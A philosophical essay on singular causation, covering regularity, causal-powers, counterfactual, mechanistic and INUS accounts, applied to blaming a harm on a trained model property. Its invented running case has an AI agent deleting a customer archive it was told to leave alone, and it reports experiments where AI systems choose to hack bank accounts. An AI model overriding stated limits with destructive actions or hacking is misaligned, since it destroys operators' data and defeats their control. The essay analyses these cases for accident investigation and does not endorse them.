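# Attributing a harmful outcome to a particular model property: Humean, causal-powers, counterfactual and mechanistic accounts of singular causation

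## What it means to say that this caused that

Singular, or token, causation is the relation between one particular event or state and the particular outcome it causes, as in "The drought caused the famine." General, or type, causation relates a kind of event to a kind of outcome, as in "Drowsy driving causes crashes." Juries, doctors who certify deaths and air accident investigators all make singular claims, and so do people who investigate AI failures. After an AI system causes harm, they may propose that a lasting feature of its model, such as a tendency acquired in training, caused that harm. Checking this claim requires the facts of the case and an account of what would make the claim true. Philosophers disagree about which account is right.

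### Singular and general claims

Suppose a translation model tends to drop the word "not" from long sentences, and in general this tendency causes faulty warnings. A factory uses the model to translate a safety manual, the translated manual instructs technicians to touch a live terminal, and one of them burns a hand. But the manufacturer had left the "not" out of the original, and the model translated the sentence accurately, so the tendency played no part in this burn.

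In another version of the story, the original is correct and the translation keeps the "not", but the model also tends to spell out abbreviations. In this manual, that lengthens the text and moves the warning to the back of the page, where the technician misses it. This time the model's tendency does contribute to the burn, although spelling out abbreviations does not cause burns in general.

A singular causal claim can be true when the corresponding general claim is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* (2022) gives an example from Michael Scriven, in which a smoker reaches for cigarettes, knocks over an ink bottle and stains the carpet. The reaching caused the stain, but reaching for cigarettes does not cause stains in general. A general claim can also be true without any instances. For example, drinking a quart of plutonium causes death, though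 nobody has ever drunk one. And a singular cause can run against the general tendency. Glennan (2011), in *Singular and General Causal Relations*, retells Elliott Sober's story of a squirrel that kicks a golf ball off its line to the hole, after which the ball bounces off an acorn and drops in. Such kicks make a successful putt less likely, but this kick helped cause one.

Philosophers disagree about which sort of claim rests on the other. Generalists, in Glennan's terminology, hold that a singular claim is true because the case falls under a general law or regularity. Singularists, Glennan among them, hold that individual instances of causation come first and that a general claim describes a pattern in them. Ellery Eells held that neither rests on the other. Donald Davidson thought that a person can know that one event caused another without knowing any law, but that some law must cover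 the pair. Even a generalist needs more than a true general claim about the model, because the law has to apply to the case at hand. In the first version of the manual story it does not apply, because the model never dropped a "not".

Experiments on groups leave the same gap. In *How to Learn about Causes in the Single Case*, Cartwright (2022) explains what an ideal randomised trial can show. The treatment and control groups in such a trial differ only in the treatment and its consequences, so the difference between their average outcomes equals the treatment's average effect on the individuals. If that average is above zero, the treatment contributed to the outcome in at least some of them. The trial does not show which ones, and the treatment may have had the opposite effect on others. Cartwright calls this "Where's Wally?" evidence. If a model with some tendency does more damage over a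 thousand test tasks than a version without it, the tendency did harm in some of those tasks, but the accident under investigation was probably not one of them.

### Four accounts of the claim

In *Metaphysics of Causation*, Kistler (2025) reviews theories based on regularities, probabilities, powers, counterfactuals, interventions, and processes or mechanisms, and concludes that none provides a complete reductive analysis. Four of these approaches clearly differ on what a singular causal claim means.

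On the regularity account, which goes back to David Hume, to say that this spark caused this fire is to say that the spark came just before the fire, the two were in contact, and fires regularly follow sparks of that sort. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation* summarizes Hume as arguing that we experience one thing following another but never a necessity that makes it follow. On this account, whether this spark caused this fire depends partly on other sparks and other fires. Kistler objects that people ordinarily suppose that whether one event caused another depends only on what happened at and between the two.

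The causal-powers account starts from what things can do. Salt can dissolve in water because of its structure, and it keeps this power even in a dry jar. On this account, to say that something caused an outcome is to say that it exercised such a power on that occasion and thereby contributed to the outcome, not just that it had the power. In *Nature's Capacities and Their Measurement*, Cartwright reverses the Humean order by treating singular causal claims as primary and the general causal claims of science as claims about the capacities things have.

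On the counterfactual account, to say that c caused e is to say that c made a difference to e. In the simplest version, which Hall states in *Two Concepts of Causation* (2004), event c caused event e if both occurred, the two are wholly distinct, and e would not have occurred if c had not. David Lewis's definition, which *Making a Contribution and Making a Difference* restates, also counts c as a cause if a chain of such dependences leads from c to e. Cartwright denies that the simple version is just what "caused" means, though it is often taken to be. She also denies that the only way to establish a singular claim is to compare the case with a matching one that lacks the cause, since investigators blamed a failed O-ring seal for the loss of the space shuttle Challenger without such a comparison.

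On the mechanist account, a cause is connected to its outcome by a mechanism, an arrangement of parts whose interactions bring about a result. Craver's review, *Stuart Glennan, The New Mechanical Philosophy*, quotes Glennan's later formulation, in which c causes e if and only if a mechanism exists by which c contributes to the production of e. Glennan's example is a toilet, in which the handle pulls a chain, the chain opens a valve, the tank empties, and a float drops and lets in fresh water. To say that this caused that is to say that the cause worked through some such mechanism on this occasion.

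### Producing an outcome and making a difference to it

The four accounts may not all describe the same relation. Hall argues that the word "cause" covers two relations, dependence and production. Dependence means only that event e would not have occurred without event c. Production is what people mean when they say that one event generated another or brought it about. The two usually occur together, which Hall thinks is why the distinction went unnoticed, but either can occur without the other.

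Glennan's example of production without dependence is a firing squad. One soldier's shot makes a wound that kills the prisoner, but any of the other shots would have been enough, so the prisoner would have died without it. Hall's example of dependence without production is a bombing raid. Suzy flies the bomber and Billy escorts her in a fighter. Hundreds of miles from her, Billy shoots down an enemy pilot who would otherwise have shot her down. The bombing depends on Billy's pulling the trigger, but nothing passes from his gun to her bombs. Hall calls this double prevention, because Billy prevented something that would have prevented the bombing. Omissions are similar. Glennan observes that a driver who fails to brake and hits the car in front made a difference by not braking, but the car's forward momentum produced the collision.

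Hall distinguishes two causal relations, production and dependence, because he thinks the principles people rely on in reasoning about causes contradict one another if they all concern one relation. People assume that a cause of a cause is itself a cause, that a continuous series of events links cause to effect, and that the causal character of a process depends only on the process and the laws of nature, regardless of what else is present. They also assume that dependence is enough for causation. Suppose Billy runs to stop Suzy from throwing a rock at a window, trips over a tree root, and arrives too late. Had he not tripped, the window would have survived, and had he not run, he would not have tripped. If dependence is enough, and a cause of a cause is a cause, then Billy's run helped cause the window to break. Hall avoids this result by applying the first three principles only to production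 and assigning the fourth, along with causation by omission, to dependence.

Hall offers this grouping of the principles as a working hypothesis and concedes that ordinary causal talk may be messier. Some philosophers reject the split and hold that only production is causation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jonathan Schaffer objects that many ordinary causes turn out to work by double prevention. For example, Pam fires a catapult at a window by releasing a catch. The catch was preventing the launch, so she only removed an obstacle, but it is uncomfortable to deny that she caused the window to shatter. In *Causal Reality*, Strevens wants to keep what is right in Hall's distinction within a unified picture that has one kind of causal reality and two levels of discourse about it.

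The distinction matters to anyone running an investigation, whatever its metaphysical standing, because different questions call for different relations. Hall argues that decisions call for dependence. A weak player who cares only that her team wins should stay on the bench if the team is certain to win without her, even though she could help produce the victory only by playing. Similarly, an engineer deciding whether to retrain a model needs to know whether the harm would go away. Explanations use both relations. Suzy's throw explains what led up to the window breaking, and Billy's tripping explains why it broke even though he was on his way to stop her.

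### What a trained model is, and what a property of it may be

A language model is a program that computes with a very large collection of numbers, called weights. During training, an algorithm runs the program on large amounts of text, and later on tasks with graded answers, and adjusts the weights in small steps to bring the outputs closer to the desired ones. The weights normally stay fixed while people use the model.

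The input, also called the context, contains the operator's instructions, the conversation so far and any documents for the task. The software splits this text into short pieces called tokens. It then uses the weights and the input to compute a probability for every token that might come next. It draws one token at random according to those probabilities, a step called sampling, then adds the token to the input and repeats the computation. The same weights and input can therefore produce different outputs on different runs. An agent is a model with software that carries out some of the model's outputs as commands, for instance to list or delete files, and feeds the results back into the input. The context has a maximum length, and the software may shorten or drop older text in a long session.

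By "a property of the model", people often mean a behavioural tendency to produce outputs of a certain sort, with some frequency, over many inputs of a certain sort. They may also mean an internal representation, a pattern in the intermediate numbers of the computation that recurs whenever the input concerns a particular subject. Both have their basis in the weights, which are the same on every run, so a property is a standing condition. Hall, like many philosophers, takes causes to be events, but he uses "event" broadly enough to include the presence of oxygen at the time of a forest fire. In that broad sense, the presence of a tendency in a model at the time of an accident is also an event.

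The requirement that cause and effect be distinct is harder to meet. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, having yellow bananas on it does not cause a T-shirt to have yellow shapes on it. Similarly, if "the tendency" were merely a summary of what the model has done, including this accident, it could not have caused the accident. The phrase has to refer to something about the model that existed before the accident.

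### The invented case

The worked example from here on is an invented case. An operator tells an AI agent to free disk space on a company's server and to leave the customer archive alone. Later in the session the agent deletes the archive.

The candidate cause, P, is a tendency acquired in training to put finishing the task above stated limits. One rival explanation, L, is that the sentence about the archive had dropped out of the agent's context before the agent issued the command. Another is that the limit was in the context and the agent was more likely to spare the archive, but sampling happened to produce a rare continuation. Nobody disputes that the agent had permission, A, to delete files, including the archive.

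The archive would have survived without A, and in the sense of "cause" that Hall calls egalitarian, A is as much a cause as anything else, just as oxygen is a cause of a forest fire. People seldom mention such conditions when asked what happened. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré proposed that causes are the abnormal conditions and that normal ones form the background. Permission to delete is normal for an agent with cleaning duties. If company policy had forbidden it, people would probably name A first among the causes.

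Even if tests proved that the model has P, they might not explain the loss. If L holds, the input contained no limit for P to override, and a model without P might have been just as likely to delete the archive. Unlucky sampling is harder to separate from P, because any effect P had came from shifting the probabilities from which the software sampled.

Production and dependence also lead to different conclusions here. L is an absence, and on Hall's view an absence can be a cause only in the sense of dependence. The same may be true of P. Suppose that a stated limit normally makes deletion improbable and that P works by weakening this restraint. Then P prevented what would have prevented the deletion, as Billy did for the bombing. An investigator who counted only production as causation would have to conclude that P did not cause the deletion, even though the archive would have survived without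 P. If P instead raises the probability of any command that completes the task, it more plausibly helped produce the deletion. The two cases differ in how the network computes its probabilities, and a log of the agent's commands could look the same in both.

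## Stating the claim: which outcome, which property, compared with what

Investigators can test the claim that property P caused the agent to delete the archive only after they specify how much of the event needs explaining and what the agent would have been like without P. If two investigators specify these differently, they can run sound tests on the same model and reach opposite conclusions, because they are testing different claims.

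### Which outcome, in how much detail

Several descriptions fit what happened in the invented case. The agent issued a particular command at a particular moment, it deleted the archive, and the company lost its customer records. The causes differ with the description. Random sampling helped determine the exact wording of the command, so P could not fully account for it. If the company had no second copy, the loss of the records also depended on that, which is not a fact about the model.

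The philosopher Stephen Yablo proposed proportionality as a guide for matching causes to outcomes. Suppose a pigeon that has learned to peck at red targets of any shade pecks at a scarlet one. According to *Proportionality* (2021), Yablo holds at least that it is preferable to cite the target's red colour as the cause, and more strongly that the red colour caused the peck and the scarlet colour did not. The pigeon would have pecked at a crimson target too, which the claim about scarlet leaves out.

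Yablo's *Superproportionality and Mind-Body Relations* states the rule precisely. One candidate cause screens off another if the effect would still have occurred with the first present and the second absent. A property's "parts" are the weaker properties that come with it, as being red comes with being scarlet. A cause must screen off whatever it is part of, and none of its own parts may screen it off. Scarlet fails this test because red, which is part of it, screens it off.

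Which cause is proportional depends on the effect. *Proportionality and Causal Dependence* ties proportionality to how fully a causal claim represents the dependencies relevant to a specified effect. If the outcome is that the agent deleted the archive, the model's complete weights are too specific a cause, because a model with slightly different weights and the same tendency would probably have deleted it too. But if the outcome is the exact command, the complete weights may matter. An investigator should therefore describe the outcome using only the features that made it harmful.

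The same rule also applies to the scope of P. A tendency to override limits in every kind of task includes a tendency to override them in file-management tasks, so the narrow tendency is part of the wide one. An agent with only the narrow tendency would still have deleted the archive. Under Yablo's rule, the narrow tendency is therefore the better candidate, and blaming the wide one claims more than this deletion requires. Perhaps no model has one without the other, but only evidence from other kinds of task could show that.

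A cause can be proportional to its effect even if another candidate screens it off. Once the agent had issued the command, the archive would have been lost whatever tendency lay behind the command, so the command screens off P. This does not disqualify P, because the command is not a part of P. Yablo uses the term "superproportionality" for the stricter demand that a cause screen off all other candidates and that none of them screen it off, and he argues that hardly anything would meet it. He calculates that if each comparison is as good as a coin toss, the chance that no candidate survives is 56% with two candidates and 98% with five.

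### Whether a lasting property can be a cause

P is a standing condition, and Gilbert Ryle thought that lasting traits are the wrong sort of thing to be causes. In *Cognitive Abilities as Macroscopic Dispositional Properties*, Kistler recounts Ryle's example of a man who passes the salt out of politeness. He is always polite, so what made him pass the salt just then must be an event, such as hearing a neighbour ask for it. Kistler sides with John Stuart Mill, who held that stable conditions contribute to an effect just as much as changes do. A constant voltage and the resistance of a wire together determine the current, although neither changes.

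Fred Dretske's distinction between triggering and structuring causes covers both kinds of factor. A triggering cause is the event that starts a process, and a structuring cause is whatever set up the system so that such an event leads to such a result. When a visitor presses a doorbell, the press triggers the ringing, and an electrician's work years ago explains why that button rings a bell instead of switching on a lamp. In the invented case, the trigger might be a message that the disk was still nearly full. Training is the structuring cause, and P is what it left in place, like the doorbell's wiring. Finding the trigger explains why the deletion happened at that point in the session, but not why a full disk led this agent to delete the archive when it could have asked the operator what to do.

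Another objection allows that lasting conditions can be causes but denies that tendencies can. Philosophers call a property like fragility a disposition because it concerns what an object would do in certain circumstances. Prior, Pargetter and Jackson (1982), in *Three theses about dispositions*, hold that every disposition has a causal basis, that it is distinct from this basis, and that it is not itself causally active. McKitrick (1999), in *The Metaphysics of Dispositions*, gives the example of a wine glass. The bonds between its molecules make it shatter when struck, and they are the basis of its fragility. An eggshell is also fragile but has a quite different structure, which is a reason to think that fragility is not the same thing as either structure. McKitrick then sets out what she calls the "no work" argument, that if the bonds explain why the glass shattered, its fragility makes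 no further causal contribution. Similarly, one might argue that a model's weights and input fix the probability of every token, so a "tendency to override limits" makes no further contribution to the output.

Philosophers have answered this in different ways. David Armstrong identifies a disposition with its basis, so the disposition causes whatever the basis causes. McKitrick rejects the assumption that one complete explanation excludes all others. Yablo points out that if a pigeon pecks only at crimson patches, the crimson is enough to make it peck, yet nobody would conclude that the patch's being red made no difference. In a later article, *Are Dispositions Causally Relevant?*, McKitrick considers several tests of relevance, including counterfactual dependence and explanatory power, and concludes that dispositions are relevant on the most plausible accounts.

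An investigation can proceed without settling this dispute. Prior, Pargetter and Jackson agree that a disposition has a basis that is causally effective, so they could read "P caused the deletion" as a claim about the basis of P. The distinction between disposition and basis still matters in practice, because two models might both have P through quite different arrangements of weights. A single arrangement might also support both P and another tendency, just as, in McKitrick's example, a single basis in metals accounts for their conducting both heat and electricity. Removing the basis of P could then also remove the other tendency, such as the agent's persistence in long tasks.

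### Explanations that explain nothing

Saying that a model deleted a file because it tends to delete files is like the explanation Molière mocked, that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue". Proportionality doesn't rule out such explanations and even favors them, because a narrower tendency fits the outcome better. The best fit would be a tendency to delete this archive in a session exactly like this one, which merely restates the event.

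According to Kistler, it is trivial that fragile things generally break when they fall, because that is what "fragile" means, but it is not trivial that this particular glass broke because it was fragile. A fragile glass can survive a fall onto a surface mounted on springs, and a glass that is not fragile will break if it lands on a mine. Blaming the glass's fragility means saying that, apart from the fall, the main property responsible belonged to the glass and not to its surroundings. Similarly, blaming P means denying that the session alone accounts for the deletion, as it might if the instruction about the archive had gone missing. That denial could be wrong, so the claim has some content.

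Citing P to explain the deletion is of little use if the deletion is the only evidence for P. Kistler illustrates this problem with phlogiston, a substance that chemists once thought burning bodies released. The theory predicted that the residue would weigh less than the original body. When the residue was heavier, the theory's defenders could keep it only by supposing that phlogiston had negative mass, for which they had no other evidence. Kistler's rule is that when a supposed power does not have its expected effect, there must be an interfering factor that people can detect independently.

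For P, this means looking at other tasks. If the agent also breaks limits that stand in its way when its tools and limits are different, the investigator has evidence of P that does not depend on the lost archive. If it sometimes keeps to a limit, the investigator needs to explain that too, for instance by showing that the limit did not hinder the task. If the investigator merely declared that P was dormant on those occasions, no result could count against the hypothesis.

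*Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026), which is about using test failures to choose new training data, makes a similar point. A single failed test item does not establish why the model failed, because the cause may have been an unstable output, an ambiguous question or a fault in the software that reads the answers. The paper therefore looks for consistent behaviour across a "capability slice", a group of items that share similar conditions. What a group can support depends on how varied its items are, so near-copies of the fatal session would establish only a tendency to act that way in nearly identical sessions.

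### What a model can do and what it tends to do

A test for a capability can miss a tendency. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, propose that a model can do something if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". They say a model "tries" when the best explanation of its output is that the output was directed at the task, and they do not assume that the model has a will. There must be some set of background conditions in which the model succeeds whenever it tries, over a range of test questions.

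Harding and Sharadin's test for "trying" compares how a model responds to different changes in its input. Suppose a model answers 57 to "What is 23 + 34?" It may be adding, or it may be following an earlier instruction to answer 57 to everything. A model that is adding should change its answer if 23 becomes 24, but not if the question is reworded as "the sum of 23 and 34". Harding and Sharadin admit that such behavioural evidence cannot always decide between explanations, and that doing so may require looking inside the model.

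To measure a capability, they discard the outputs on which the model was not "trying" and then look for any conditions in which the remaining outputs reliably succeed. Both steps would hide P. An agent might respect limits perfectly whenever it is "trying" to, yet seldom try, and the discarded runs would be the ones that reveal this tendency. Success under the most favourable prompt also does not show what the agent does under the prompt the company used. To measure a tendency, an investigator has to count every run, under conditions like those of actual use.

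*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) defines capability by the probability that a model solves a given task within a fixed computing budget. The model counts as reliably capable if this probability is above one threshold, and success is practically impossible if it is below another, close to zero. An agent that could respect limits but rarely does would not be reliably capable on this definition, but Harding and Sharadin would say it has the ability. Anyone reporting that the agent "was unable to respect the limit" therefore needs to state which definition they are using.

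The difference matters in the invented case. The agent can clearly delete files, but so can an agent that never touches a protected one. It is unclear whether this agent can respect a limit. Perhaps it was trying, in Harding and Sharadin's sense, to avoid the archive and mistook which folder contained it. Its failure would then be one of skill, and P would have played no part in it. An investigator could check by having the operator protect a different folder. If the agent's commands then avoid that folder, it is responding to the limit.

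The claim also depends on where the model ends. Harding and Sharadin identify a language model with the function that scores each possible next token. They treat prompts, sampling settings and most of the surrounding software as background conditions, though they say that very complex software may amount to a new model. They regard the boundary as largely conventional. On their convention, the software that shortens a long context is not part of the model, which is why L is a rival to P. Someone investigating the whole product might count the loss of the sentence as a property of the product.

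### Compared with what

People often leave a "rather than" unstated when they make causal claims. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adapts an example of Dretske's in which Susan steals a bicycle from a shop that catches every thief. She was arrested because she stole the bicycle rather than buying it, but not because she stole the bicycle rather than a canoe. Jonathan Schaffer concludes that causation relates four things, so a full claim has the form "this, rather than that, caused this outcome, rather than that one".

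In the invented case, the alternative to deleting the archive could be leaving it alone or moving it to cheaper storage. P may explain why the agent did not leave the archive alone. The agent may have deleted the archive rather than moving it for a more ordinary reason, such as lacking a tool for moving files.

The alternative to P is harder to choose. One option is an earlier checkpoint, a copy of the weights saved partway through training. If P developed later, the checkpoint lacks it, along with everything else the model has learned since then. It might spare the archive only because it cannot work out which folders are taking up space. The comparison shows the effect of all the later training without isolating P's share.

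Suppressing P in the deployed model is a closer comparison, because the agent keeps most of its skills. The comparison is less close if the change affects more than P. If P shares its basis with the agent's persistence, suppressing P may make the agent give up before it reaches the archive, and the investigator could mistake this for respect for the limit.

A developer deciding how to train the next model may want to compare the deployed model with one trained differently. The other model could lack P and still delete the archive, for example because it gets a file name wrong. That would show that using the other training method would not have saved the archive, but P may still have played a part in the actual deletion.

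### Why people single out one cause

People picking one cause out of many consider more than abnormality. Hart and Honoré observed that they also favour free and deliberate human actions over natural events. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reviews later experiments on chains of events, in which people generally rate the event closest to the outcome as more of a cause than earlier ones. This preference almost disappears if the earlier agent broke a norm and the later one did not. People also give higher ratings to actions that someone intended or could foresee.

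In March 2026, Carro and Lagnado reported five online experiments with British and American participants. Each participant read a story in which money disappeared from hacked bank accounts. They rated, on scales from 0 to 100, how far each party had caused the loss, how much it was to blame and how well it could have foreseen the result. They also rated how likely the loss would have been without that party's contribution. The table gives the causal ratings from the studies with one human and one AI system. The effect size is the average gap between a participant's two ratings, divided by the standard deviation of that gap.

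| Study and story | Participants | AI | Human | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: user asks for money, AI chooses to hack | 50 | 80.4 | 42.2 | 0.78 |
| 2: user orders the hacking | 54 | 62.2 | 82.0 | 0.52 |
| 2: user asks for money, AI chooses to hack | 56 | 79.5 | 50.9 | 0.69 |
| 2: AI chooses both goal and means | 52 | 78.1 | 48.0 | 0.58 |
| 3: AI orders a human to hack | 78 | 56.6 | 83.1 | 0.67 |
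| 3: AI asks for money, human chooses to hack | 82 | 25.3 | 92.2 | about 1.8 |

The last effect size is calculated from the test statistic because the value printed in the paper, −0.28, is inconsistent with it. When one party ordered the hacking and the other carried it out, participants rated the human as more of a cause than the AI in either role. When one party only asked for money, participants gave the higher rating to the party that chose to hack, whether human or AI. In Study 1, 26% of participants' explanations for their ratings referred to intent or foreseeability, 20% to autonomy and 18% to broken norms. Only 6% mentioned the AI's capabilities.

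Study 4, with 159 participants in the final sample, added the AI's developer, who either released the system despite tests showing that it could attack banks or skipped the tests. Participants rated the developer about as causal as the user who ordered the hacking, and about as causal as the AI that chose it. Compared with Study 2, adding the developer lowered the ratings of the user but hardly changed those of the AI.

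In Study 5, 160 participants read about an AI made of two components, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. When the user had only asked for money, participants rated the tool 78.4 and the language model 68.7. They rated the user 25.0, about half the 50.9 in Study 2, although the user had done the same thing in both stories. Carro and Lagnado also report that splitting the AI lowered its rating from 79.5 to 68.7, but 68.7 is the rating of the language model alone, and the tool scored almost as high as the undivided AI. The two studies used different participants, with an average age of about 38 in Study 2 and 45 in Study 5, so the split may not account for the whole drop in ratings.

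These ratings are poor evidence of what an outcome depended on. When the user ordered the hacking in Study 2, participants rated the user about 20 points higher than the AI as a cause. Yet they thought the loss was about as unlikely without the user (24) as without the AI (22). Participants also judged only people and systems, not a property of a model. Still, the results suggest two ways a report on the lost archive could mislead its readers. Calling P "the cause" adds a judgement about what was abnormal or improper, and dividing the AI into more components may make the operator seem less involved. "A cause" is safer, and the judgement about norms can then be stated separately.

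### The claim about the archive

An investigator could now put the accusation against P as follows:

> The operator told the agent to leave the customer archive alone, but instead of leaving it in place, the agent issued a command that deleted it. One cause was P, a tendency, acquired in training before this session, to take forbidden steps in file-management tasks when those steps help to finish the task. The comparison is with the same model, given the same input, permission, tools and sampling settings, but with P suppressed.

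The claim fails if the model shows no such tendency in other file-management tasks. It also fails if L is true and the instruction about the archive had already dropped out of the context. If the instruction was still in the context and the tendency is real, the investigator still has to find out whether the archive was lost because of P or because of unlucky sampling.

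## Looking for a regularity that covers the case

On the regularity account, P caused the loss of the archive only if the loss fits a pattern that holds in other cases. An investigator who accepts this account studies other sessions to find which conditions always lead to such a loss. The account has become more elaborate since Hume, because many simple patterns connect things that do not cause one another.

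### From constant conjunction to laws

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Regularity and Inferential Theories of Causation* (2021) states the three conditions from the spark and fire example more strictly. On this version, an event c causes an event e if and only if c is next to e in space and time (directly or through a chain of neighbouring events), c comes before e, and an event of e's type follows every event of c's type.

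The regularity theory doesn't require causes to have hidden powers, and people can look for regularities by observing which events follow which. Hume thought the feeling that a cause forces its effect comes from habit, because people who have often seen one kind of event follow another come to expect the second when they see the first. Interpreters disagree about whether Hume himself held the regularity theory.

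P meets the first two conditions, because it had been in the weights since training and was still there when the agent computed the command. It fails the third condition, because an agent with P finishes many sessions without deleting anything protected. Most everyday causes also fail the third condition. For example, striking a match often produces no flame.

John Stuart Mill answered that, strictly speaking, the cause of an event is the whole set of conditions that together guarantee it. Some of these conditions are negative, meaning that something that would have prevented the effect is absent. For the archive, the set would include P as well as the permission to delete, the nearly full disk and the absence of any software that blocks dangerous commands.

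Mill also required the pattern to be a law of nature. The cock crows before sunrise, but the crowing does not cause the sun to rise. Mill, Frank Ramsey and David Lewis explained the difference between laws and accidental patterns without appealing to powers. On their "best-system" account, there are different ways to organise the truths about the world into a deductive system. A system is simpler if it has fewer axioms, and stronger if more truths follow from them. The laws are the generalisations in the system that best balances simplicity and strength. If several systems tie, Lewis counts only the generalisations common to all of them as laws.

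According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics worry that this balance depends partly on how people prefer to organise their knowledge. A more immediate difficulty for an investigator is that no law of nature is about language models. A regularity about P would therefore hold only for certain models in certain surroundings, and could at best follow from the laws together with facts about those models. The investigator needs a version of the account that allows for a fixed background.

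### Mackie's INUS condition

J. L. Mackie, writing in the 1960s and 1970s, proposed a form of regularity that allows for several different sets of conditions, each of which may be enough for the same effect. A house burns down after a short circuit if there is oxygen and no sprinkler, and it also burns down if an arsonist sets it alight with petrol. The full regularity lists all these sets, joined by "or". It holds relative to what Mackie called a causal field, the circumstances that the investigator keeps fixed.

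A single factor, such as the short circuit, is usually an INUS condition, which is an insufficient but non-redundant part of an unnecessary but sufficient condition for the effect. On Mackie's theory, a factor caused the effect on a particular occasion if it was at least an INUS condition and the rest of that sufficient condition was also present.

In the invented case, let D stand for the deletion of the archive. The field includes the clean-up task, the operator's instruction at the start, the nearly full disk and the absence of any freak result in sampling. Suppose that within this field every session fits the following regularity:

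> D if and only if (A and P) or (A and L)

The table gives the possible sessions.

| Permission (A) | Tendency (P) | Instruction lost (L) | Archive deleted (D) |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | no | yes |
| yes | no | no | no |
| yes | no | yes | yes |
| yes | yes | yes | yes |
| no | either | either | no |

Suppose the investigator finds that A and P held in the session where the archive was deleted, and L did not. P is insufficient for the deletion, because an agent without permission deletes nothing. P is non-redundant in the set "A and P", because an agent with permission but neither P nor L does not delete the archive. The set is unnecessary, because A and L together also lead to a deletion. It is sufficient, because the agent deletes the archive in every session where both A and P hold. Since both held in this session, P was a cause of the deletion, while L was not because it was absent.

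By the same reasoning, A was a cause too. An investigator who doesn't want to cite the permission can move it into the causal field. Mackie gives the comparable example of a person's birth, which is not a cause of death relative to a field in which the person has already been alive for a while.

Later versions of the theory include a factor in the regularity only if some pair of cases shows its effect, as De Souter (2025) explains in *A reductive INUS theory of causation*. In one case the factor and the outcome are both present, and in the other both are absent. The rest of the factor's own set is present in both cases, and no alternative set is complete in either. The first two rows of the table are such a pair for P. An investigator therefore needs at least one session where an agent without P had permission, kept the instruction in its context and left the archive alone.

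### A law that nobody can state

Few investigators could write down a complete regularity of this kind, but Davidson's view that some law must cover each cause and its effect does not require them to. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Anomalous Monism* explains, the law need not use the words used to describe the two events. In Davidson's example, a hurricane reported in one newspaper causes a catastrophe reported in another the next day. Laws of physics may cover these events even though no law connects newspaper reports.

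Similarly, "P caused the deletion" can be true even if no strict law mentions limits, archives or tendencies. The relevant law might concern the arithmetic that the computer performs on the weights. An investigator therefore cannot dismiss the claim merely because agents with P sometimes respect limits.

The existence of such a law does not support the claim either. In principle, the weights, the input and the random numbers used in sampling together determine every token, so some exceptionless regularity covers the deletion whether the cause was P, the missing instruction or an unlucky draw. Mackie's condition is more useful in an investigation because it requires P to be a non-redundant part of the regularity.

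### Events that happen only once

Suppose a giant meteor caused the extinction of the dinosaurs. On the simple theory, this is true only if a similar extinction follows every similar meteor. But a later meteor could not wipe out the dinosaurs, because they are already extinct. Kistler also objects that regularity accounts make whether this meteor caused the extinction depend on meteors elsewhere in the universe.

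A defender can describe the events in more general terms, such as a huge impact and the death of animals that could not survive the conditions it created. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that a refined theory might derive the extinction from a rich background theory and hypotheses about the circumstances. That would explain how a unique event can fall under general principles.

Bertrand Russell raised a related problem, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls unrepeatability. A cause described fully enough to guarantee its effect will probably never occur again, and nobody can tell causes from coincidences in a pattern with one instance. If the operator misspelled a word in the session that led to the deletion, then every session exactly like that one, misspelling included, has led to a deletion. Only a comparable session without the misspelling could show that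 the deletion did not depend on it.

An investigator can produce such sessions more easily than a geologist can produce meteors, because the investigator can run the same weights on thousands of similar tasks, using copies of the server. This solves the practical problem of finding instances but does not answer Kistler's objection.

### Which events count as alike

Every regularity theory needs a way to sort events into kinds. Sessions with and without P look much the same if the outcome is described as "the agent deletes a file", but they may differ sharply if it is described as "the agent deletes something the operator told it to leave alone".

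On the best-system account, what counts as a law depends partly on what counts as a simple description, so grouping events by the laws they fall under still depends on the categories people use. Lewis accepted that some properties are "natural" ones that mark objective similarities, and he often treated this as a basic fact without further analysis, but investigators have no list of the natural properties of language models.

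The choice of kinds can change the answer about unlucky sampling. Suppose, to simplify, that one random number between 0 and 1 determines whether the agent issues the command that deletes the archive. With P, the agent issues it if the number is below 0.3, and without P, only if the number is below 0.001. In the session where the archive was deleted, the number was 0.0005, so the agent would have deleted it with or without P.

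An investigator might treat "below 0.3" and "below 0.001" as two factors. Permission, P and a number below 0.3 then form a sufficient set with no redundant member. All three were present, so P was a cause. Another investigator might treat the number as one factor with three ranges: below 0.001, from 0.001 up to 0.3, and 0.3 or more. The set containing P then requires a number in the middle range. No such number came up, so P was not a cause. De Souter excludes the first method with a rule taken from the philosophers Michael Baumgartner and Christoph Falk, which requires factors to be logically independent. The two factors break this rule because any number below 0.001 is also below 0.3.

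### Two effects of the same cause

Barometers fall before storms without causing them, because a drop in air pressure causes both. Mackie saw that his theory had not escaped the problem of telling such correlations apart from causes. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy defends the theory on this point by observing that storms also occur where there is no barometer. But this shows only that a barometer is unnecessary for a storm, and the "U" in INUS allows a cause to be unnecessary.

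He used an example from Russell. The factory hooters sound in Manchester at five o'clock, and workers in London then go home. Consider a set with three members:

- The Manchester hooters sound.
- Nothing is present that would make them sound at another time.
- Everything is in place in London for the workers to stop at five.

The first two conditions guarantee that it is five o'clock, and adding the third guarantees that the Londoners stop work. Without the sounding of the Manchester hooters, the other two conditions would not be enough. The hooters are therefore an INUS condition for the Londoners' stopping work.

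The same thing can happen with an agent that writes out its reasoning before it acts. Suppose that P makes the agent write in urgent terms ("space must be freed immediately") and also makes it delete the archive. A tight deadline from the operator, T, makes the agent write urgently too but does not make it delete anything protected. With the permission now in the fixed background, and U standing for urgent wording, the regularities are:

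> U if and only if P or T
>
> D if and only if P or L

If the agent writes urgently and has no deadline, it must have P, so it deletes the archive. "U and not T" is therefore sufficient for D, and neither part is redundant. On Mackie's theory, the urgent wording would count as a cause of the deletion. An engineer who relied on this might train the agent to write calmly without stopping it from deleting archives.

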